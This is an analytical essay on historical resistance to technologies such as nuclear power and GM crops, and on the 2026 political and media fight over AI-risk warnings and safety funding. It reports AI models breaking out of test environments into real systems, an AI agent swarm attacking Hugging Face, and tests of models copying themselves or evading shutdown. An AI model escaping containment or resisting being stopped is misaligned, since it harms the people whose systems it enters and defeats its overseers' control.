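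Expected growth in electricity demand fell sharply, for reasons unrelated to protest. Until 1972 utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 7 percent a year or more, but the 1973 oil embargo raised electricity prices and slowed the economy. Forecasts made in 1981 ranged from 1.8 to 4.2 percent a year, depending on the region. At 7 percent a year, demand nearly doubles in a decade (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97), while at 3 percent it grows by about a third (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). A utility that had planned to add 10,000 megawatts over the decade would then need only about 3,600.

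Money also became scarcer. Private utilities raised 30 percent of their new capital from outside investors in 1965 and 53 percent in 1980. Costly borrowing hurt reactors more than other plants because reactors were more expensive and took longer to build.

However, opposition could have added to the financial problems. If protests led to stricter rules that made a plant slower and more expensive to build, the utility might run out of money and cite finance as the reason for canceling. The Energy Information Administration judged that regulation alone could not justify a cancellation but could make a plant uneconomic in this way. Conversely, a regulator's refusal does not prove that opponents won. Wisconsin refused to certify one reactor because its regulators doubted that the state's customers needed the power.

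Opposition accounts for 6 percent of the reactor cancellations if only the six state refusals count as the work of opponents, and for at most 43 percent if every cancellation that utilities blamed on regulation counts too. Even that range is unreliable, because it includes refusals and rules that had other causes and leaves out protests that contributed to cancellations only by raising costs.

Lower demand should have hurt coal plants too, but between 1972 and 1982 utilities canceled only 39 plants that burned fossil fuels, with about a fifth of the capacity of the canceled reactors. Falling demand therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although the greater cost of reactors might account for much of the difference. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares nuclear and coal plants across states. Nuclear plants cost more to build where politics leaned toward environmental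 protection, but coal plants did not. The study treats this as only suggestive evidence that local opposition raised costs, which seems right, since those states may also have differed in wages or building conditions.

Nuclear reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much, according to AI Impacts, which puts most of the blame on safety rules that kept changing during construction. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists intended this or regulators simply had no incentive to get plants built. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 50 years of American nuclear plant construction and found that safety rules were only one of many factors behind the excess cost, MIT News reported. To the researchers' surprise, repeating an existing design cost more than building it the first time.

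French reactor construction costs rose much less, according to *Can America build nuclear again* from AEI, a Washington think tank. That suggests national policy mattered, but France also had a single state-owned utility building standard designs. The comparison relies partly on *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, in which Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compiled cost records for 349 reactors. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) accuse them of cherry-picking data and hiding the real costs.

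The nuclear industry's decline began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which is popularly blamed for it. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only 13 over the next four years. They had already canceled 52 of the 100 reactors before 1979. Utilities eventually abandoned every reactor they ordered after 1973, according to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. The accident may still have made a recovery less likely.

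Some of the later opposition came from commercial rivals. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that growth in the number of nuclear plants fell sharply after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. In the United States, fossil fuel companies' donations to members of Congress increased and became associated with votes against nuclear power, and newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertisements began to publish more articles against it. This resembles the tobacco strategy in reverse, because the companies benefited from fear of a competitor's product. But American orders had ended in 1978, so the lobbying could only have delayed unfinished plants or prevented new orders. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributes the slowdown in democracies to longer construction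 delays.

Lower demand and expensive capital would probably have ended many American orders for nuclear plants even if nobody had protested. Opposition probably made the remaining plants slower and more expensive to build, and may have done more to prevent a revival than to cause the original collapse. The lasting effect of opposition could be large, because builders usually learn to cut costs by building. Lang (2017) calculates that nuclear power could now cost about a tenth of what it does if early trends had continued to 2015. This assumption is very optimistic because it extends a few years of rapid progress over four decades.

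### What the cases share, and how AI differs

| Case | Could outsiders see the site? | Who could build it? | What could people use instead? | Did scientists agree to restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No | A small number of laboratories | Safer experiments | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No | Governments | Other weapons | Many American scientists did |
| GM crops in Europe | Yes | A few seed companies | Ordinary seed | Mostly not |
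| SCoPEx | Yes | One research team | Computer models | Divided |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Utilities and a few manufacturers | Coal and gas | Divided |

In every case, few organizations could build the technology, and the people who gave it up had a tolerable substitute. Visible sites helped protesters against reactors, crops and the balloon, while the lack of visible sites helped the Soviet Union cheat. Scientists' consent mattered most at Asilomar, because the field was so young that a few respected people could influence nearly everyone in it.

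AI has some of these features. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and they need data centers that neighbors can see and oppose. But as AI Impacts points out, an outsider may struggle to tell whether a data center is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine. A nuclear plant, by contrast, is recognizable early in construction. Existing AI tools might partly substitute for superintelligence, but a company that believes its rivals are about to build superintelligence is unlikely to settle for them.

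Companies also have stronger financial incentives to develop AI than nuclear power. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a utility cannot sell, while an AI company can charge for what its models do. A reader commenting on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a company can train and release a model within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Reactors take far longer to pay for themselves, so politicians who restrict AI would give up quicker and more obvious gains than those who restricted nuclear power.

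Armed forces also want AI, which is a serious problem for proposed AI treaties. Nixon could renounce biological weapons without weakening the military much because the United States had nuclear weapons. If generals expect AI to decide wars, a president will find it much harder to give up. The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention also gives each side reason to suspect the other of cheating on an AI treaty.

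AI is also easier to copy than a nuclear reactor. Training a frontier model is expensive, but the result is a set of files that a thief can duplicate. Rules are therefore most likely to work if they apply before or during training.

Partial success in limiting AI may not be enough. AI Impacts notes that someone worried about nuclear waste will consider two plants about twice as bad as one, so halving the number of plants is a real gain. But a single uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger everyone. Italy could largely avoid the risks of its reactors by closing them, but banning superintelligence within its borders would not protect it from one built elsewhere.

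### The case against the comparison

AI Impacts looked for technologies that people resisted, so its collection can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds. If opponents had fought 100 technologies and stopped 5, a researcher who studied only those 5 would find that opposition always worked. This error, which comes from studying cases chosen for their outcome, is called selection bias.

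A list of technologies that opposition slowed leaves out cases where opposition failed, such as the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of eminent scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government against rushing to build it. President Harry Truman ordered work to go ahead three months later, and the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. Few could build the weapon and many scientists opposed it, but military rivalry with the Soviet Union outweighed both. The hydrogen bomb may be a closer parallel to AI than GM maize is.

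The temptation in some of the successes may also have been weaker than it seems. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring the world $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits by mid-century, but that a single large country would gain only about $10 billion a year on net. Much of the global benefit would go to people who don't decide whether to deploy geoengineering. The group's biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who stood to gain.

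Several of the delays also ended. Biologists resumed their experiments within a few years, the EU began approving GM crops again, and investors are now funding geoengineering technology that Harvard would have tested on a tiny scale. A temporary delay can still be valuable if people use it to make the technology safer. Biologists used theirs to develop weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. That took only a couple of years, but nobody knows how long it would take to learn to control a superintelligence.

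## Public messages and media coverage about AI risk

Paul Berg's 1974 letter paused some genetic experiments because nearly every scientist who could run them complied. AI researchers who raised a similar alarm in September 2026 got a more divided response. News of one researcher's resignation reached a very large audience, and the heads of several AI companies then called for slower AI development. President Trump called the danger a hoax, and some of his allies said someone had organized the panic.

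### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. On September 8 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure is probably a count of views, which can include repeat views by the same person.

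More senior people had already said much the same to far smaller audiences. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a nearly identical complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views in two days. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter also drew less attention.

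Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference mainly to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centers earlier in the year. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. People who still worked at Anthropic also supported Coxon. Hubinger said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, and Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate."

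Luck may also have played a part. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call it an "availability cascade" when a claim seems more and more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Something trivial can start one, such as which popular accounts happen to repost a message first. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. It is also not evidence that somebody arranged the audience.

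Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before he would have owned any shares in the company. He still had shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. News outlets called him a whistleblower, but he mostly offered a forecast, along with an account of his colleagues' beliefs.

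Politicians from both parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell." Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

### The companies' appeal and the president's answer

On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of AI. ABC News reported that he worried a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman agreed that weekend and said the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also called for more oversight.

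Trump answered on September 14 in a series of social media posts. He wrote that an AI takeover was a "HOAX", that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's live interview at a conference run by the podcast *All-In*. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump assured thousands of technology executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over." Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments.

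Trump wrote about motives, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them, but did not explain why AI could not escape human control. He did not deny every danger, since he claimed credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In a September 19 post quoted by Lind (2026) in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, he wrote that the government would be "looking for BAD" in AI and could deal with it through the existing courts.

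These posts defend a policy and attack its opponents without examining the risk, so they fit the description of politicized skepticism better than anything Baum found in 2018, although Trump may believe everything in them.

Trump opposed AI regulation before the posts appeared, so they cannot have caused his opposition. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials considered reviewing frontier models before their release. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump weakened the plan for a 90-day review after his adviser David Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI development. Their argument concerned speed and competition with China, not whether the danger was real.

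If the "hoax" posts had an effect, it was more likely on other Republicans, who were divided. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, expressed mild caution and urged the companies to regulate themselves. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, planned to speak alongside Sanders and Coxon in favor of stricter controls. Basu reports that people inside AI labs fear that warnings about catastrophe will be seen as opposition to Trump. If that happens, a Republican who privately agreed with Cruz would have a reason to keep quiet.

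### The claim that someone organized the panic

Sacks, a venture capitalist, spent a year as Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's science council. On the episode of *All-In* after Coxon's resignation, he and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming election and to growing competition from open-source AI. On Fox, he called Coxon's warnings "a well-orchestrated media op" meant to scare the public into accepting a government takeover of AI, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Advisor Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot*. He was milder with CBS News, saying, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

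Sacks had made the broader accusation long before Coxon was widely known. In November 2025, Roytburg (2025) reported Sacks's claim that a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had caused public distrust of AI. Sacks used the term for a network of billionaires who support effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of the movement's donors fund AI safety work. Sacks has also included former Biden administration officials in the network.

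Conservative websites took up the idea quickly. In *The Birth of a Panic*, published on PJ Media by September 11, Thorne (2026) described the "orchestrated launch" of a panic. Two weeks later, in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, Smith (2026) wrote on PJ Media's sister site RedState that a public relations firm had been involved, although Coxon had denied having outside help.

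If Smith is right, Coxon was less than candid, which is a fair reason to trust him less about how his warning spread. How much this supports Sacks depends on what the firm did. Many people would hire someone to handle reporters after a post drew 100 million views, but if the firm planned the posts in advance, that would be evidence of an organized launch. Even then, a firm can't simply buy an audience that large. The newsletter Obsolete observes that the AI industry would have a much better image if it could. A planned launch also wouldn't explain why Hubinger and Benton, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon.

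Sacks has better evidence for his claim that people who want regulation made use of the moment. Sanders, for example, openly cited the news in support of a bill.

### The study of 10,000 posts

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published on September 25 in the newsletter Model Republic, argues that the AI industry and its political allies were themselves running a messaging campaign against people who warn about AI. Tyler Johnston works for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and campaigns for them to take safety more seriously, so he is not a neutral observer.

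Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X. The searches also identified dozens of accounts spreading the message that AI safety advocates are extremists, frauds or tools of some hidden interest. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and plotted how often each appeared. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left." Others criticized METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

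Versions of these arguments had circulated for a long time, but Johnston found that all of them spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. Amodei's essay four days later also contributed, and Johnston thinks it probably explains why critics began attacking METR.

Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for the industry. They included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and three advocacy groups that oppose AI regulation (Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future). The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message in favor of "Americanism, not effective altruism." But some frequent posters had no known connection to the industry, such as Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger." A few were on the left and dismissed fear of AI as industry hype.

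The timing of the posts is weak evidence of whether they were coordinated, because both unconnected opponents of AI regulation and people following instructions would start posting when the topic is the biggest story in the country. Better evidence would be messages and payment records, or many accounts using the same unusual wording within minutes, which strangers would be unlikely to do by chance.

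The choice of accounts could also exaggerate the industry's share. If 50 political professionals write 100 posts each and 5,000 ordinary users write one each, both groups have written 5,000 posts, but a list of the most active accounts will contain only professionals. Johnston has good evidence that people with a financial or political interest took a prominent part in the backlash, but much weaker evidence that they created it. The evidence can't show whether they believed what they wrote.

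The study would also be more informative if Johnston had done the same with accounts that promoted Coxon's warning. Those accounts might well have included many employees of safety groups, posting in a similar burst. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to get their message about AI risk to the public, and he concludes only that the accusation fits the accusers as well as it fits their targets.

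### Money on both sides

There is better evidence of hidden payments from before September. Build American AI is a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes candidates who favor AI regulation. In the spring of 2026, a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. The agency approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers, and she published the details in WIRED, as Obsolete recounts.

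Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer." The second posed as an opponent of AI and posted violent messages, including one with a picture of an assault rifle. If they are right, an industry group was helping to make its critics look dangerous. Leading the Future did respond to a separate report that a contractor had used AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. It blamed an outside vendor and said it had ended the relationship.

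Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future. OpenAI says he gave it in a personal capacity and that no outside group represents its views, but a Washington policy strategist quoted by Obsolete says congressional offices routinely treat the group's wishes as OpenAI's. Baum thought it possible in 2018 that a company would voice concern about superintelligence while money from its leadership went to fighting regulation, as has happened here. The donation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies issue warnings to bring about more regulation, unless OpenAI's executives want different things.

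Donors on the safety side have interests too, and Sacks is entitled to ask what they paid for. For a speaker on any side, it matters whether they disclosed the money and whether they would have said the same thing without it. By this standard, there is little concern about a researcher who has worried about AI for years and openly takes a grant from a safety foundation, or about an investor who argues against regulation under his own name. There is more concern about a person secretly paid to repeat a message, whether the message is that AI will kill everyone or that China is about to win.

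### How journalists covered the warnings

Some critics thought the press had accepted Coxon's warning too readily. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the British science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He gives the example of a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, said that a chance of extinction above 10 percent within a decade was "not unreasonable." The presenter only expressed shock, and Ball wishes she had asked where such a number comes from.

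That request is reasonable, since nobody can calculate the probability of extinction from data, and an estimate of 10 percent expresses a judgment. It would also be reasonable to ask skeptics for the basis of their confidence. But Ball offers examples rather than a count, and during the same period conservative sites were publishing articles that called the panic a fraud. To test his claim properly, researchers would have to sample articles from many outlets and record how often each reporter questioned the warning or quoted someone who disagreed.

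Ball thinks the press gave an industry's own story too little opposition. Historians of tobacco make the opposite complaint, that cigarette makers demanded balance from reporters to keep a weak case alive. Balanced coverage misleads readers when the evidence strongly favors one side, but AI experts are still divided over superintelligence, so leaving out either side would be more misleading.

### Whether superintelligence is near

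In the essay he published after the resignation, Newport makes the most direct case that superintelligence is a long way off. He says that making large language models (the AI behind chatbots) bigger will not be nearly enough, and that many key innovations are missing. The labs expect their models to supply these innovations by programming better versions of themselves. Newport thinks this avoids the technical question, because futurists have promised self-improving machines since the 1960s without showing how to build one.

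He also has a plausible account of the attack on Hugging Face. In his account, OpenAI wanted a good result on a hacking test, so it took a common type of AI agent, removed restrictions, added dangerous features and released many copies into a poorly secured environment. On this view, the attack shows that OpenAI was negligent but reveals little about whether machines are close to surpassing people. However, OpenAI was not the only careless company, as Anthropic disclosed a similar escape within about a week.

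Newport's claim about missing innovations is hard to test because he does not list them. One of his readers replied that AI had made rapid progress during 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that does not depend on language, and that any missing innovations would probably arrive within the next few years.

Another reader objected that such tests are self-contained exercises and don't measure raw intelligence. This is partly right, because a model can master a test and still do open-ended work poorly. But rapid progress on hard tests makes it less safe to assume that whatever models still lack will take a long time to find. Skeptics have a stronger case for saying that nobody knows how much is missing than for saying that a great deal is.

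Another argument from a reader of Newport's is that superintelligence is impossible in principle. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. According to the Lucas-Penrose argument, humans can sometimes see that such a statement is true when a machine bound by the rules cannot, so a machine will always need human help somewhere. But this rules out only a machine that never errs and surpasses people at everything. A system much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks could make mistakes, fail to prove some true statements, and still be impossible to control.

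In September, Amodei was worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This would not require superintelligence, and the agents could be worse than people at many things. Newport, who expects "cyber mayhem," seems close to Amodei on this risk.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

People on both the left and the right suspect that AI companies gain from frightening the public, though they disagree about how. Alexander lists advertising and distraction from present harms among the suspected motives, but he thinks the most popular theory is that the companies want rules only a few of them could meet.

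His best evidence against all of these is that people with nothing to gain are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Two of the three scientists usually called the godfathers of AI, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger, and neither works for a major AI company. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried. If financial interest explained who gives warnings, one would expect them to come from LeCun rather than from Hinton and Bengio.

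Alexander also describes what Amodei did at OpenAI before he had his own company. In 2017 Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, to work on avoiding one. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley remembered Brockman repeatedly asking how this would help the company raise money and win. If Amodei had invented the fear for profit, he is unlikely to have started by annoying his colleagues with it.

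Alexander adds that such a corporate plot would be "incredibly dumb." This is less convincing, because companies sometimes adopt bad strategies. Still, telling the public your product may kill them can attract customers, but it also invites lawsuits and bans. When Trump asks why executives would request ruinous rules, he assumes that regulation would hurt their companies, while the theory that they want to shut out competitors depends on regulation helping them. A critic can't rely on both unless the rules would ruin some companies and protect others.

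*The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026) makes a version of this argument that most of this evidence does not refute. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, thinks the insiders are entirely sincere. But he considers them ideologues, because so many AI safety researchers belong to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to better reasoning, and he thinks its members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. In his view, their warnings serve as marketing whether they intend it or not. He expects each company to abandon its promises as soon as they become inconvenient.

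Evidence that Amodei was worried in 2013 doesn't count against Karpf's argument, because Karpf would have expected it. The survey is a better answer, because hundreds of academics presenting papers at large conferences are unlikely to have learned their fears in one online community. Karpf's distrust of voluntary promises does not depend on his view of Rationalists. People who think superintelligence is extremely dangerous have at least as much reason as he does to want limits that companies can't abandon.

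### Whether fear draws attention from present harms

Ball and Karpf are among the critics who object to the way talk of extinction frames the subject. Ball holds that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its technology as inevitable, the work of geniuses, and too powerful for outsiders to understand. Citizens who accept this will ask how to survive AI instead of whether they want it in their schools and workplaces. Karpf fears that companies will make everything worse as they rush toward an imaginary future.

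The argument is strongest where time is scarce. A legislature passes few technology bills in a session, so a bill about superintelligence may displace one about discrimination. But worry about one danger can also make people more receptive to others. In September, Barack Obama urged congressional Democrats to make AI a central issue, mentioning safety, the protection of children and job losses together. The Hugging Face attack, a present harm, was among the events that got people talking about future harms. Neither example shows what would have happened to coverage of jobs or discrimination if Coxon had said nothing.

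### Whether rules would do more harm than good

Most arguments against new rules do not depend on doubting the danger. According to Moriarty (2026), *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China in AI and that overregulation could make it lose that lead. If the United States paused and China did not, the pause could change only who builds a dangerous system.

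The 90-day review that Sacks opposed would have lasted between a third and a half as long as the lead he described. It would probably have shortened that lead by much less than 90 days, because companies could have kept training new models while officials tested finished ones before release. Limits on training itself would shorten the lead more.

Altman replied that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," and he looked to international coordination to keep a slowdown from helping China. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about China within the labs, which helped them justify pressing ahead. Talking Points Memo compares the China argument to the old claim that it was pointless for America to burn less coal and oil if other countries burned more. The comparison shows that companies find such arguments convenient, but it doesn't refute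 them. A country that limits its emissions still reduces warming a little, whereas a country that gives up the lead in AI might not reduce AI risk at all.

Others think existing law is enough. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks told the labs they were free to slow down on their own and said product liability should discipline them, rather than a system of government approval. Lind argues that AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defense, each of which already has its own rules, rather than one thing to regulate. He cites Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and pointed out that the law contains no exemption for AI. But Khan also wrote that the government must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcement of existing laws, so she supports only part of his argument.

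Liability works well for ordinary harms because a company that expects to pay for the damage its product does has good reason to make the product safer. It works badly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, since a firm worth $100 billion loses no more from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $100 billion one. After human extinction, there would be no court and nobody to sue. People who think extinction is a fantasy can reasonably be content with liability, so on this question the disagreement over rules results from a disagreement over the risk.

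Karpf would have favored strict federal oversight under a different president, but he does not trust Trump's appointees to carry it out competently. He would rather slow the industry by opposing data centers until a later government can rebuild the necessary expertise. But rules might then come too late if the people warning of danger in the next few years are right.

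## Government funding for AI safety research

Officials need people who can test frontier models and study how to control them, whether they want to regulate AI or show that it needs no new rules. Governments began funding much of this work only in 2023. Officials who doubt the danger could easily end this funding, so budgets are a fairly direct test of whether skepticism has weakened AI safety. So far there is little sign in American and British budgets that skepticism has reduced funding, but the American institute has lost its leaders and stopped publishing its results.

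### The Lighthill report

Skepticism has led to cuts in AI research funding before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university research. He saw value in automation and in computer models of the brain, but thought the work meant to connect them, such as building general-purpose robots, had largely failed. One reason he gave was the "combinatorial explosion." A program that considers 10 possible actions at each step must compare 100,000 sequences to plan 5 steps ahead and 10 billion to plan 10 steps ahead, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones. The council cut its support, and only a few British universities kept substantial AI programs. The government resumed large-scale funding in 1983, when it was worried about Japanese competition in computing.

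Lighthill doubted that AI would work, and he was not writing about its dangers. A government that shares his doubt will spend less on all AI work, including safety, while one that thinks AI is powerful but harmless will spend freely on AI and little on making it safe. A widening gap between spending on AI and spending on AI safety is therefore better evidence of skepticism about AI risk than a cut across all of science.

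### The 2023 letter to NIST

In late 2023 the Biden administration created the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. On December 14 six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the agency's plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They complained that findings in the field were often self-referential and had not faced enough outside criticism, and they wanted NIST to judge applicants on scientific merit through an open process. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), an announcement from the office of Representative Valerie Foushee, one of the signers, presents the letter as a call for care in funding the research.

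Some of the concern was about RAND, a think tank that had helped shape Biden's executive order on AI. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) describes RAND's ties to technology billionaires and to effective altruism. Given their later conduct, the signers were probably not trying to stop the grants, as an opponent of regulation making the same complaints might have been. In February 2024 three of them, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, asked for an additional $10 million to set up the institute, according to Office of Representative Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported that four senators from both parties had made the same request in January.

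Obernolte, a California Republican, has since gone much further with a bill to put the institute into law with $20 million a year through 2032, which the committee approved unanimously in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he called even that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. His doubts about the quality of safety research seem to have been useful intellectual skepticism. They may have made NIST more cautious about grants, but he evidently wanted better research rather than less of it.

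### The National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of university computer science. In 2023 it opened a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems to fund research on how to guarantee that AI systems behave safely even in conditions their designers did not foresee. It planned to award about $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, supplied $5 million of that. The first grants totaled $10.9 million.

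This was a tiny part of NSF's budget, and plans to shrink the whole agency are now the main threat to such programs. For 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress for $4.0 billion for NSF, $4.8 billion less than Congress provided in 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Skepticism about AI risk is very unlikely to be the reason, because a cut of more than half would hurt chemists and geologists as much as AI safety researchers. Congress may refuse the cut. The Senate's draft, summarized in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, includes $8.8 billion for NSF.

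### New names

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety." Three days later Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

Three days is very little time to redesign an institute, so Britain may not have been simply following Washington. British officials may have anticipated the new administration's preferences, but they also had their own reasons. According to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*, Kyle wanted the institute to focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government called the change a "reset" and linked it to an economic growth plan it had published in January.

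The American change looks more political. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), in May 2025 the administration was considering a name that included "safety," and an early draft of the announcement gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. Within days the Commerce Department chose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. WIRED had reported in March that NIST was removing "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with the institute's outside partners. In the new text, NIST asked them to help reduce "ideological bias" and improve economic competitiveness.

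By October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence," and the State Department has ordered its staff to use his term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). In this usage the term covers any AI, so the name does not mean that the center studies machines more capable than people.

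The officials who consistently replaced the word "safety" probably wanted to distance themselves from the people who use it. That fits politicized skepticism, but renaming the sponsor of a safety test doesn't change the test's results. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, still described the center in 2025 as a place to ask, "Is this a safe model?" He added that the government was "not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

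### What the institutes study

The British institute's research topics changed little when it was renamed, so the "reset" in London did little harm to work on loss of control. The AI Security Institute still lists alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend) among its research areas, along with the control of systems that do not. It also tests whether models can copy themselves or evade attempts to stop them. A few months after the renaming, it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research with Anthropic, Amazon and Canada's safety institute (Greenberg, *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project*).

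The US government shifted its emphasis toward industry. The Commerce Department told the renamed center to serve as companies' main point of contact in the government and to help them develop voluntary standards, according to SSTI, an American organization that follows science policy. ETCentric adds that the center was to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. It is awkward for the center to defend the industry abroad while judging its products at home.

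Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, write that with more money the center would test commercial AI for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, study Chinese models, and assess how fast AI is progressing. They do not mention loss of control. An official might leave it out because they consider it science fiction, or just because they prefer to focus on dangers that existing tests can measure. The institute had also concentrated on cyberattacks and biology under Biden, so the turn to security began before Trump's officials arrived.

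### What the governments paid

Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2026, out of at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, according to the spending agreement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Members of the House repeated both figures in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The institute's amount was the same in 2024 and 2025, according to *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the software vendor Granted AI. If so, the institute received as much in Trump's first year back in office as it had under Biden.

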